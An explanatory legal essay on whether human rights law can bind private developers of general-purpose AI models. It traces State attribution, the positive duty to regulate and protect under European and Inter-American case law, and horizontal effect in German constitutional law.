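# Can human rights obligations reach private developers of general-purpose AI?

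## Who owes human rights duties, and where does an AI developer stand?

Human rights law sets out what a State owes to the people under its power. Much of it rests on treaties that governments concluded after the Second World War, such as the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966). Individuals hold the rights in these treaties, including the rights to life, privacy and free expression, and States owe the corresponding duties because they are the parties to the treaties.

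Private companies build the most capable AI models. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide what their models learn, which dangers to test for and when to release them, and those decisions can damage interests that human rights treaties protect. A model may repeat someone's medical history to a stranger, or rank job applicants lower because of their surnames. If a ministry had built the model, the person harmed could accuse the State of violating a treaty right, but the treaties provide no equivalent complaint against a company. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, pointed to "the absence of any binding human rights obligations" on businesses in international law, and argued that victims, governments and companies need clarity about their position.

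The Council of Europe, the organisation of 46 States behind the European Convention, reads the Convention the same way. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, a chapter by government experts in its handbook on AI, states that the Convention does not "impose human rights obligations directly" on businesses without a public function. A company that sells a chatbot ordinarily has no public function, unlike one that runs a prison for the government. Depending on the right, someone with a complaint about an ordinary business may bring a claim against the State for failing to prevent or address the abuse.

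The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is guidance and binds no court. The Council's Steering Committee for Human Rights adopted it in November 2025 to help officials apply existing treaties to AI, chiefly where public bodies such as courts, police forces and hospitals use it. The committee expressly declined to predict the outcome of future cases. These limits affect how much weight the handbook's bolder claims deserve. For instance, the chapter on businesses says that States must protect people through "mandatory human rights due diligence obligations" throughout the life of an AI system, meaning laws that make companies look for risks to people's rights and act on them. The handbook cites no judgment for this claim, and judges could disagree with it if a claimant quoted it in court.

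### What a State owes

Lawyers commonly divide a State's human rights duties into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1999), the expert body that monitors the UN treaty on matters such as food, housing and health, used this division to explain the right to food and said the same three duties apply to every human right.

Suppose a town draws its drinking water from a river. To respect the townspeople's right to water, the State must not arbitrarily cut off their supply. To protect the right, it must stop others from destroying that supply, so it has to act if a tannery upstream poisons the river. To fulfil the right, it must help those who have no safe water to get it, perhaps by laying pipes to outlying houses.

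An AI developer is in roughly the same position as the tannery. The State owes the duty to protect, and that duty affects the tannery only through permits, inspections and fines. If the State does nothing, a human rights court can condemn only the State's inaction. It cannot order the tannery to stop, so a claimant may win the case and the river may still stay dirty until the government acts.

The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between negative obligations, which forbid the State to violate a right itself, and positive obligations, which require the State to take steps to secure the right, including against private parties. The duty to protect is a positive obligation, and most of the argument about AI developers depends on it.

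The UN human rights office applied the older scheme to AI in a 2026 report. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary of that report, the office holds States directly responsible when they use AI in public functions such as welfare or border control. It also says States must regulate private actors, including developers, throughout the production chain.

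### The courts and committees

Most of the law on harm by private actors comes from the rulings of four bodies. These bodies differ considerably in what they can order and whose complaints they can hear.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Anyone who claims that a member State of the Council of Europe has violated their Convention rights can apply to the Court, normally after trying the national courts, and its judgments bind the State concerned. The Court interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions, so it could apply the 1950 text to police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

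The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applies the American Convention on Human Rights to the Latin American and Caribbean States that have accepted its authority. It decides cases and gives advisory opinions on what the Convention requires. Its May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency set a demanding standard of care. The UN office has since applied that standard to AI, according to *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca's commentary on the office's 2026 report.

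The UN Human Rights Committee consists of 18 independent experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It considers complaints from individuals against States that have accepted the procedure, and it publishes "general comments" on what the Covenant means. Courts and governments take its views seriously, but Lane notes that its views on individual complaints are not legally binding.

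The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, belongs to a separate legal system from the Strasbourg court. It interprets EU law, including the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, usually because a national court has asked it a question during a case. Some EU law binds companies as well as States, so the Court of Justice has had to decide when one private party can rely on a Charter right against another.

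None of the four can hear an individual's human rights complaint against the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The United States has ratified the Covenant but has not accepted its complaints procedure, and it never ratified the American Convention.

### What a developer decides

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and that other businesses can build into many products. The model is the trained software underneath a product such as ChatGPT, and the same model may also power a bank's help desk or a programmer's assistant. The developer, which the EU's AI Act of 2024 calls the provider, is the company that trains the model and first makes it available. A deployer, such as the bank, is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, often without having helped build the model.

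The Council of Europe divides the life of an AI system into eight activities, including planning, data collection, testing, supply, monitoring and retirement. For a developer of general-purpose models, these activities fall into three decision stages: training, evaluation and deployment.

To train a model, the developer gathers a huge amount of text, images and computer code, much of it from the public internet. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model predicts this material well. The model picks up knowledge and skills from the material, along with some of its personal details and prejudices. The developer then teaches the model how to behave. People write example answers or compare pairs of answers, other AI models increasingly do some of the comparing, and further training pushes the model towards the answers that scored well. Someone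 at the company therefore chooses which data to use, who does the labelling and on what terms, and what the model should refuse to do. García Salamanca gives exploitative work in data labelling as an example of a foreseeable harm that escapes effective regulation, since the labelling may take place in one country and the sale in another.

Evaluation means finding out what the trained model can do and how it behaves. The developer chooses what to test, such as whether the model treats men and women differently or will explain how to make a poison. It also chooses whether its own staff, an outside organisation or a government institute does the testing. Most importantly, it decides what follows from a bad result, because testing does not reduce a danger if the developer may release the model whatever the tests show.

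Deployment begins with release, when the developer can either keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and may monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The choice at release limits what the developer can do later, because it can quickly change or switch off a model it hosts but cannot recall published copies of the weights.

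These stages overlap. The Council of Europe notes that the activities in its list often repeat and need not follow in order, and the whole cycle may restart when a system or its intended use changes substantially. A permit that a regulator grants once, on the day of release, would therefore cover a product that the developer may keep changing for months.

### Why a model with no fixed use is hard to regulate

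A tannery is relatively easy to regulate. It stays in one place, its waste has a known composition and the people at risk live downstream, so an inspector can take a sample and compare it with a legal limit. A single-purpose AI system is harder, but the regulator can still work out what to check from its purpose. If a system ranks job applications, the regulator can collect the rankings, compare the results for different groups and ask the employer to explain any gap.

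A general-purpose model has no single use to start from. The same model may help to draft a will, tutor a child and summarise an asylum claim, each time inside software from a deployer the developer may never have dealt with. Each use affects different people and rights. A regulator who examines the model before release has to guess how it will be used, and a test that clears it for one use may reveal little about another.

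Lane distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. Developers may find it extremely hard to foresee what a machine learning system will be able to do, and nobody can be sure how others will later use an existing system. Lane's example is the military use of systems that nobody intended for war. The 2022 article concerns AI in general, but its second point applies more strongly to a model that the developer sells for no particular purpose. Lane also describes supply chains in which many companies contribute hardware and software to a single system, and those who deploy it may not understand it. García Salamanca adds that when such a chain crosses borders, there may be no single State that oversees all of it.

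According to García Salamanca, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights argues that this difficulty does not excuse a State that does little. Researchers have already documented biased and mistaken automated decisions, the High Commissioner reasons, so a State cannot claim ignorance of them, and the opacity and reach of AI call for more care from governments. The argument is strong for documented harms but much weaker for an ability that no model has yet shown, because the State has had much less warning of it.

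Generality also has one advantage for a regulator. A few companies train the most capable models, and when one of them corrects a fault in training, that fault can disappear from every product that uses the new version. No authority could inspect every bank, school and clinic that deploys a model. This is the practical reason to ask what the law can require of developers, even though it would be simpler to leave the matter to the businesses and agencies that use their models.

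### Four routes to a developer

A human rights duty could reach a developer in four ways, which differ in who owes the duty and whom the injured person sues.

The law can attribute a developer's conduct to the State, treating it as the State's own. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General Comment No. 24* (2017) lists the usual grounds: the company acts on the State's instructions or under its direction or control, it exercises governmental authority, or the State adopts the conduct as its own. If a security service directed a company to train a surveillance model, the company's conduct might meet the test. Training a model for the open market probably would not. The Council of Europe's handbook largely leaves attribution aside because the private sector carries out most of the work on AI systems.

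The State's duty to regulate does not depend on any such link. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) accepts that the Covenant's obligations bind States and do not have "direct horizontal effect" between private parties in international law. It adds that a State fully meets those obligations only if it also protects people against private persons and companies, so far as the right can apply between private parties. A State may violate the Covenant by permitting private harm, or by failing to take appropriate measures or exercise due diligence (reasonable efforts, with no guarantee of success) to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. The injured person's claim is still against the State, for its own failure and not for the company's act.

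In a private claim, by contrast, the injured person sues the developer and either relies on the right itself or asks the judge to interpret ordinary law, such as negligence, in light of that right. Lawyers call this horizontal effect. The Covenant does not provide for it, so the claimant needs a national constitution or EU law that does. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights observes that some legal systems allow direct claims against businesses, and cites a 2017 South African judgment that imposed positive duties on a property owner.

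Finally, a legislature can pass a law that binds companies. Governments often do this, and the Committee mentions existing laws on discrimination, employment, the environment and consumer safety that apply directly to businesses. The EU AI Act is such a law for AI developers. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also address companies directly but are not binding.

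A State with a treaty duty to protect people from companies will usually meet it by legislating. The developer is then bound by the statute and supervised by its regulator, and the treaty applies to it only indirectly. The treaty matters most where the State has passed no statute, or only a weak one, and someone asks a court to hold the State responsible for that failure.

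## When does a State answer for harm done by a private company?

A State can be responsible for harm done by a company if the company's conduct is attributable to the State or, separately, if the State failed in its own duty to prevent the harm or respond to it.

In 1979, students stormed the United States embassy in Tehran and took the staff hostage. The International Court of Justice did not treat the attack itself as Iran's act, because there was no proof that the State had sent the students. But Iran had still broken its duty to protect the embassy, because its forces did nothing to stop the attack or end it. Within two weeks, Iran's leader endorsed the occupation and declared that it would continue. The Court held in 1980 that the occupiers were acting for the State from then on.

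### When a company's conduct counts as the State's

Under the rules on attribution in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a State answers for its own organs, from ministries to town councils, and for private parties only in a few listed situations. The Commission is the UN body that codifies international law. Its articles, published with commentary, are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. The limit on responsibility for private parties is partly meant to respect people who act on their own account. In theory, the Commission observes, a State could answer for every person or company linked to it by nationality or incorporation.

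A company's conduct counts as the State's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is exercising it at the time. The Commission's examples include a security firm whose staff guard prisoners and an airline with powers of immigration control. If a railway company has police powers, the State answers for how the company uses them but not for how it sells tickets. The Commission calls this a "narrow category" and adds that a company does not fall within it merely because the law permits its activity. Holding a licence therefore does not by itself make an AI developer's conduct the State's.

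If a statute let a company decide asylum claims with its own model, however, those decisions would count as the State's, even if the company exceeded its powers. The company's earlier choice of training data for a model it sells to everyone would probably not count as the State's.

The State also answers for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák, writing on cyber operations, treats these as three independent standards, and the Commission agrees that any one of them is enough. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the particular conduct that did the harm.

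The International Court of Justice took a strict approach to attribution in 1986, in a case about the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom the United States armed and paid. It held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels, but not for everything they did. Despite the "heavy subsidies", Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control" over an armed group. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was concerned with the guilt of individuals, not the responsibility of States. The International Court of Justice kept to its own test in 2007.

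A government contract or subsidy would therefore rarely be enough to attribute a developer's conduct to the State. A ministry that buys ten thousand chatbot licences usually leaves the developer to decide what data to use and which safeguards to build. A grant towards a data centre involves even less direction. If a rebel army that depended on American money was not acting for the United States, a software company with many other customers is unlikely to be acting for a government that supplies part of its income.

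A contract can still be good evidence if it orders the wrongful act, as it might when a security service commissions a surveillance model. If a ministry uses an ordinary commercial model to refuse benefits unlawfully, the claimant does not need these rules, because the refusal is the ministry's own act.

Public ownership is not decisive either. The Commission notes that international law generally respects the separate identity of companies, including those that a State sets up and owns. It cites a case in which a State-owned oil company seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the State, since nobody had proved that the State used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, a company's conduct was attributed to the State because the government had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result.

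Finally, a State may adopt private conduct as its own, as Iran did with the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. General approval is not adoption, so a minister who welcomes the launch of a new model does not make the State responsible for it.

The European Court of Human Rights sometimes uses looser language. According to the Council of Europe, a State may answer for private abuses when it acquiesces or connives in them, which could cover officials who knew what a developer was doing and deliberately did nothing. In practice, such a case may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to regulate. Most claims about AI developers would have to rely on a failure to regulate, because few developers will meet the tests for attribution.

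### How courts built the duty to protect

*X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985) concerned a girl with a mental disability who lived in a privately run home. The day after her sixteenth birthday, the son-in-law of the home's director woke her at night, took her to his room and raped her. She could not file a criminal complaint herself, so her father went to the police. The prosecutor dropped the case. A Dutch appeal court found that it could not help, because the relevant offence required a complaint from the victim herself and no rule let a parent complain for someone over sixteen who was unable to do so.

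The Dutch government argued that the girl could have sued her attacker for damages. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was too little protection against such a serious wrong, which only the criminal law could effectively deter. The right to respect for private life, in Article 8 of the European Convention, may require a State to act even in disputes between private individuals. No official had harmed the girl, but the gap in Dutch law violated her rights, and the Netherlands later amended its Criminal Code, according to CRIN's *X and Y v the Netherlands*, a summary by a children's rights organisation. Sweden lost a similar case in 2013 because its law gave a 14-year-old girl neither a criminal nor a civil remedy against a stepfather who had tried to film her secretly, as LawEuro's *Factsheet* on the protection of minors explains.

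The Inter-American Court of Human Rights broadened the duty in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988). In September 1981, armed men in civilian clothes, driving a car without number plates, kidnapped a student, Manfredo Velásquez, in the Honduran capital. He was one of 100 to 150 people who disappeared in Honduras over about four years, and he was still missing seven years later. Three petitions to the courts for his release and two criminal complaints achieved nothing.

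The Court held that a State must organise its whole government to secure people's rights. It must prevent, investigate and punish violations, and where possible restore the right and compensate the victim. Good laws do not satisfy this duty unless the government acts on them. The Court added that a State may be responsible when a private or unidentified person commits a crime, if the State did not exercise due diligence in preventing the violation or responding to it. The fact that a crime took place does not by itself prove such a failure.

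The judges did not need this statement to decide the case, because they had already found that Honduran officials carried out the kidnapping or acquiesced in it. Their statement has still become the usual starting point for cases about private crime, and the UN Human Rights Committee used the same standard in its 2004 general comment.

*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) limited the duty, since no police force can prevent every murder. A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a teenage pupil, Ahmet Osman. Someone broke a window at the Osmans' home and damaged their car, and the teacher drove into a vehicle carrying a friend of Ahmet's. In March 1988 the teacher shot Ahmet's father dead and wounded Ahmet. He then went to the deputy headmaster's home, wounded him and killed his son.

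In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes. They violate the right to life, in Article 2 of the Convention, if they fail to take steps within their powers that could reasonably be expected to avoid the risk. The Court rejected the British government's argument that a failure should count only if it amounted to gross negligence or wilful disregard (Stoyanova 2023, *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*). The Osman family still lost on this point, because the judges could find no decisive moment at which the police knew, or should have known, that a teacher was a threat to the family's lives. The judges also accepted that the police had to respect the teacher's rights.

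*K.U. v. Finland* (2008) concerned an advertisement that an unknown person placed on a dating site in 1999 in the name of a 12-year-old boy. It described him, linked to his photograph and claimed that he wanted an intimate relationship. The boy found out when a man wrote to him suggesting that they meet. The police asked the internet provider who had placed the advertisement, but the provider refused to say, citing confidentiality rules. The Finnish courts found no law that let them order disclosure for this type of offence.

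Finland argued that the boy could have claimed damages from the company. The Strasbourg court replied that he needed a system in which the police could identify the actual offender and bring him to justice. It said the legislature should have reconciled users' privacy with the prevention of crime, and that the law passed later came too late for this boy. The court did not accept that Finland had lacked time to act, because it was well known by 1999 that criminals could exploit the anonymity of the internet and that child sexual abuse was widespread. It did not ask whether any official had known about this boy or this site.

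Of these cases, *K.U.* is the closest to a dispute about a general-purpose AI model. An anonymous user misused a private company's service, and the victim had no effective remedy because the legislature had not kept up with the technology. A government with no AI statute could reply that it is not obstructing anyone, whereas Finland's own confidentiality rules had obstructed the police. This reply is only partly convincing, because in the Dutch case the Netherlands was also at fault for lacking a rule.

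### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The fullest account of what a State must do about a dangerous activity is in the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber judgment in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Four districts of Istanbul had been dumping household waste on a slope at Ümraniye since the early 1970s, when the nearest settlement was more than three kilometres away. People then built homes closer and closer to the dump without permission. In 1988 Maşallah Öneryıldız built one almost at the foot of the dump, where he lived with twelve close relatives.

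In April 1991 the district council asked a court to appoint experts to inspect the rubbish tip. They reported on 7 May that it broke the new waste regulations in several ways and that no wall or fence separated it from homes fifty metres away. Decomposing rubbish produces methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, and the tip had no system for collecting or burning the gas. The experts wrote "May God preserve us" because the homes were so close.

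The report reached all four councils on 27 May. In June the Prime Minister's Environment Office urged them to fix the defects, while the city council applied to have the report set aside and then let the application lapse. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council, which was planning modern sites elsewhere for completion during 1993, opposed that as well. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. The rubbish slid down on to some ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

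The Court held that the duty to safeguard life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" in which life may be at stake, and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It rejected Turkey's argument that the right to life should be read narrowly because otherwise simply living near an airport or a munitions factory might amount to a violation.

The judges said a State's rules for these dangerous activities must govern licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must suit the activity's special features and level of risk. The rules must compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people. The public's right to information is among the most important of these safeguards. The rules must also include procedures, suited to the technology, for finding faults in the process and mistakes by those responsible at each level.

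Turkey had safety rules, but it let the tip open and keep operating in breach of the technical standards, and it had no coherent system of supervision to make the various authorities act or cooperate. The Court found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk no later than 27 May 1991. They had the power to install a gas-extraction system, which their own regulations required, and doing so would not have taken an excessive share of public money.

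The government also blamed the residents for settling illegally beside a rubbish tip, and its own experts had assigned them a quarter of the fault. The Court gave this argument little weight because the authorities had left the family undisturbed for five years, taxed the residents and supplied them with services. Officials had not given the residents information that would have helped them judge the danger. The judges added that even a warning would not have been enough without practical measures to make the site safer.

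The Court found a second violation in the State's response to the deaths. The police and prosecutors had moved quickly, but the criminal court convicted two mayors only of neglecting their duties, an offence unrelated to the deaths. It gave each a suspended fine worth about €9.70.

A developer could point out that public authorities ran this tip, so the outcome did not depend on the words about private activities. The judges said the duty to act was especially strong because the authorities had set up the site and authorised it. No State sets up a commercial AI model in that way, and many do not license one. It is also an open question whether a model is a dangerous activity. The methane was dangerous whoever lived nearby, but a model's danger depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A claimant would probably have to show that a particular ability, such as helping to make a poison, was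 dangerous in itself.

### Factories, divers and a shipyard

The Court has applied the duty to harm that private companies caused. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a company built a plant for treating tannery waste twelve metres from a family's home, without a licence, and its fumes made people ill. The authorities were not directly responsible for the fumes, but the town had allowed the plant on its land and the State had subsidised it. The Court held that Spain had given the town's economy too much weight against the family's home and private life. The subsidy did not make the plant part of the State, but it made it harder for Spain to deny responsibility for the harm. Public money for AI might count against a government in the same way.

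Two further cases are about information. The residents in *Guerra v. Italy* (1998) lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory where an accident had once put some 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. Italy violated Article 8 because it left them waiting years for the information they needed to assess the danger, until the factory stopped making fertiliser. In *Vilnes v. Norway* (2013), the applicants had worked as divers for private companies in the North Sea oil industry. Divers who surface too quickly can suffer lasting injury, and the companies used different timetables for surfacing, which they treated as business secrets. Norway had failed to ensure that the divers could find out what they were risking. The Council of Europe reads the case to mean that the right to information also covers risks that have not yet materialised.

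*Vilnes* is useful to anyone who wants to know how a developer tested its model. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and the case shows that a State cannot always let companies keep such secrets when people's health depends on them. However, the case concerned workers in a small and plainly dangerous trade, and it does not establish that every chatbot user is entitled to the test results.

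*Brincat v. Malta* (2014) shows how a court can decide what a government should have known. Workers at a State-owned shipyard had handled asbestos for decades, and Malta said it had not understood the danger at the time. The judges looked at the available scientific research and concluded that the government knew, or should have known, of the danger from at least the early 1970s. On that approach, a government cannot defend itself by saying its officials were unaware of the research.

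### What a claimant has to prove

In most of these cases, the claimant must first show that the State knew, or ought to have known, of the danger. The State must also have had some measure reasonably available to it. The Court does not demand the impossible, and it accepts that authorities have limited money and many priorities. It also gives States considerable latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in choosing how to protect people.

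The measure must also have had some chance of working. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), a man had abused his partner's four children over many years. He had been convicted of assaulting two of them, yet social workers failed to check whether he had returned to the home. The government argued that better supervision might not have uncovered the abuse. The Court held that it was enough that the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome" or reducing the harm. The children did not have to prove that these measures would have stopped the abuse.

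Suppose a government institute tests a popular AI model and finds that it often recommends a dangerously high dose of a common children's medicine. The institute tells the health ministry, which has the power to order a correction. The ministry does nothing for eight months. Then a parent follows the model's advice and a child dies.

Like the experts' report at Ümraniye, the institute's report would make it easy for the parents to prove that the State knew of the danger. Ordering a correction or publishing a warning would have been a small burden. Nobody could be certain that the corrected model would have given the right dose or that the parent would have seen the warning, but *E. and Others* does not require certainty. The claim would be reasonably strong.

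The parents' case weakens quickly if the facts change. Had nobody tested the model for medical advice, the parents would have to argue that the State should have arranged a test or read the published research. If the parent had used a modified copy on a home computer, an order to the developer might have had no prospect of helping. If the State had no power over the developer, the parents would have to challenge the lack of legislation instead. *K.U.* gives them some support, but a court would have to decide what a reasonable legislature would have enacted, which judges are usually reluctant to do.

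### The duties to regulate, protect and investigate

Stoyanova distinguishes three types of positive obligation in the Court's case law on the rights to life and to freedom from ill-treatment. The State must have an effective regulatory framework to protect the public at large, take practical measures when a specific person is at real and immediate risk, and investigate when there is a reasonable allegation that harm has occurred.

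The duty to regulate will usually be the most useful one against the makers of general-purpose models, because it does not depend on knowing who will be hurt. A claimant need only show that the rules, or their enforcement, were inadequate for a danger the State should have known about. The gap in Dutch law that the girl's case exposed affected everyone in her position.

The duty to protect identified people requires more of the State, but it arises less often. It may require the police to guard a house or a regulator to close a site. Before a model is on the market, the authorities mostly don't know who it will harm, so the duty will seldom apply. It might apply later, for example if police learned that a stalker was using a chatbot to trace a particular woman. Even then, the duty would fall mainly on the police, who could deal with the stalker directly, and would have little bearing on how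 the developer had trained the model.

The boundary between these two duties is not always clear. In the Ümraniye case, the European Court of Human Rights referred to a real and immediate risk to "a number of persons" living near the rubbish tip, without naming them, and criticised both the regulatory system and the failure to take practical steps. A claimant might try to describe the users of a faulty medical chatbot as a similar group. Those users would be much harder to find than people living near a tip, although the company that runs the chatbot may know who they are.

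The duty to investigate arises even if nobody could have prevented the harm. The Court explained in *Öneryıldız* that after an industrial disaster the authorities are often the only people with enough knowledge to establish what went wrong. With an AI model, the developer will have much of that knowledge, because it holds the training records, test results and logs of what users asked. An investigator with no power to demand them would be in much the same position as the Finnish police. The duty would therefore probably require a State to give somebody that power, at least where a person has died.

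A remedy is separate from an inquiry, which may explain a death without compensating anyone. When no one intended the harm, a civil, administrative or disciplinary procedure may be enough without a prosecution. But the judges held in *Öneryıldız* that a failure to prosecute may itself violate the right to life if officials fully understood the likely consequences and ignored the powers they had. Even then, victims have no right to a conviction or a particular sentence.

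The Osmans' case shows that the duties are separate. The family failed to prove that the police should have protected them, but they won a different complaint because the English courts had dismissed their negligence claim without hearing the evidence. The Strasbourg court partly retreated from that second ruling three years later, in *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), but it still required that people with an arguable complaint of this kind have an effective way to pursue it.

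### How consistently do courts apply the test?

The European Court of Human Rights has declined to set out a general theory of positive obligations. Völkerrechtsblog's *Introducing the Book Review Symposium on Positive Obligations under the European Convention* calls the Court "secretive" about when these obligations arise and how far they go. Stoyanova tries to reconstruct the Court's method from its judgments and identifies knowledge, causation and reasonableness as the three main factors. In Stoyanova's account, these factors determine both how demanding the duty is and whether the State has breached it.

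It is hard to say what a State knew, because a State has no mind. Stoyanova compares the Court's approach to the law of negligence, in which a judge measures what someone did against what a careful person would have done. For a State, the judge has to imagine a diligent government and decide what it would have found out. That depends partly on what the judge thinks governments ought to look for, so two careful judges could disagree even if both have the facts right.

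The cases seem to set different standards for what a State must have known, perhaps because they concern different duties. In *Osman* the Court looked for a decisive moment at which the police should have seen a threat to life. In *K.U.* it was enough that the dangers of the internet were widely known, and in *Brincat* the Court relied on scientific publications. The difference is defensible, because it takes more specific information to justify acting against a named suspect than to justify passing a law. But the choice of duty may decide the case, since a claimant in an AI case can prove the State's knowledge much more easily when complaining about missing legislation than when complaining that the police did not intervene.

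The Court has also read the word "immediate" flexibly. The methane at Ümraniye had been building up for years, and almost two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion, yet the Court had no doubt that the risk was immediate. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), it said that courts should apply the word with the pattern of domestic violence in mind, in which attacks tend to recur and grow worse. These decisions support treating slowly developing dangers as immediate, but they do not settle whether a State must guard against a disaster that has never happened. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) contends that it must in the case of human extinction by AI.

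The "real prospect" test for causation in *E. and Others* is fairly generous to claimants, and sometimes the Court hardly examines causation at all. Stoyanova describes two techniques the Court uses to avoid it. One is to examine whether the State followed its own law, and the other is to examine whether it provided proper procedures. *Öneryıldız* fits the first. The judges did consider whether a gas-extraction system would have worked, but the question was much simpler because the city had ignored a Turkish regulation that required one.

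Under the first technique, a State that enacts detailed AI safety rules and then neglects them is, awkwardly, in a weaker position than one that enacts nothing, because its rules give a claimant a standard to use against it. Without such rules, the claimant must persuade the judges what the standard should have been. The Dutch and Finnish cases mean that a government cannot be too confident that having no rules will protect it. But those cases involved narrow gaps in the law, and it was obvious roughly what the legislature should have done about each. There is no comparable agreement about how to regulate a general-purpose model.

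The Court has most freedom when it assesses reasonableness. It can accept that a government knew of a danger and could have reduced it, and still find that it had good reasons to spend its money elsewhere. Under Article 8, the outcome is uncertain even before the Court reaches that question. Stoyanova notes that the Court tends to mix up whether private life is affected, whether the State has any duty to act and whether it has done enough. For this reason, the outcome of a claim that a model disclosed someone's medical history would be harder to predict than that of a claim about a death, for which the Court takes a general duty to protect as given.

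There is also reason to limit the duty. Human rights are meant to restrain the State, as Stoyanova emphasises, but positive obligations give it more reasons to intervene. The police in *Osman* could not lock up a man merely on suspicion, and the confidentiality rules in *K.U.* protected many users who had done nothing wrong. If courts held States responsible for every harmful exchange with a chatbot, governments would have a strong incentive to make developers monitor private conversations and report what people ask.

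## When can one private party enforce a right against another?

Horizontal effect lets a person rely on a human right in a lawsuit against a company. The effect is direct if the right itself binds the company, and indirect if the right binds only the State. In the indirect case, judges are bound as part of the State, so they must take the right into account when they interpret ordinary law such as contract or defamation.

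Suppose an accountant's clients look her up with a chatbot built on a general-purpose model and get the false answer that she has a conviction for fraud. She opens an account and spends an evening trying to get the chatbot to correct the error, until the developer's automated system closes her account without giving a reason. She can complain about the damage to her reputation and the refusal of service, but her chances of success depend heavily on where she sues.

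### The boycott of Veit Harlan

At the opening of German Film Week in September 1950, Erich Lüth, head of the Hamburg press office, urged film distributors and cinema owners to shun the director Veit Harlan. Harlan had made the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis and was now working on a new film. A month later, Lüth wrote in an open letter that all decent Germans had a duty to protest and even to boycott. The new film's producer and distributor sued, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop calling for a boycott. The court relied on section 826 of the Civil Code, which makes people liable if they intentionally harm someone in a way that offends good morals.

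On the traditional view described in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Lüth and Elfes*, the constitution did not apply to a dispute like this, because Lüth and the film companies were private parties and the Civil Code governed their relations. Lüth nevertheless complained to the constitutional court that the order violated his freedom of expression, and in 1958 he won.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted in *BVerfGE 7, 198* (1958) that basic rights exist mainly to protect citizens from the State. It added that these rights also express a set of values for the whole legal order, so judges must interpret private law in their spirit. This matters most for vague phrases such as "good morals", because the judge has to look outside the text for the standard. The constitution binds civil judges as public officials, so a judgment that ignores the effect of the right to free speech on the Civil Code itself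 violates the speaker's right.

Lüth therefore had to show that a court had given his freedom of expression too little weight, not that the film companies owed him a constitutional duty or had broken one. In the full German text, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Lueth Urteil*, the judges noted that he had no financial stake and did not compete with Harlan. He was contributing to a public debate about Germany's moral standing, and a call for a boycott is not unlawful in itself. They set the order aside and sent the case back.

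The accountant could sue the developer in a German civil court for an order to stop the false statement. The judge would have to weigh her constitutional right to reputation against any rights the developer has. She should have a good claim, but she would probably have one under ordinary law anyway. Indirect effect would help her mainly if the judge dismissed the matter as a harmless technical error, because she could then challenge the judgment in the Constitutional Court. That court would check only whether the judge had understood her basic rights, and would not correct other legal mistakes.

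A developer can also use this doctrine in its own defense. Lüth was the defendant in the civil case, and his basic right protected him from the claim. A company sued by a politician over a chatbot's answers might likewise argue that an order against it would restrict free expression.

### Football grounds and dominant companies

Private law has long protected reputation. A refusal of service is harder to challenge, because people are normally free to choose whom they deal with. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018), known as the Stadium Ban decision, limited that freedom.

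A 16-year-old Bayern Munich supporter went to an away match in Duisburg in 2006. Fighting broke out afterwards, and the police detained about fifty people, including him. The Duisburg club banned him from every football stadium in Germany until June 2008. Prosecutors dropped the case because any guilt was minor, but the club kept the ban without hearing his side.

The Court said the constitutional guarantee of equality creates no general duty of equal treatment between private parties. But the clubs had opened their matches to a large public without selecting who could attend, and exclusion seriously affected a person's ability to take part in social life. The clubs therefore needed a factual reason to exclude someone, and had to make reasonable efforts to establish the facts, normally hear the person first, and give reasons on request. The Court mentioned that a monopoly or a position of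 structural advantage might create similar duties. The supporter still lost because a well-founded concern about future trouble was enough to exclude him, and he had been able to put his side to the civil courts.

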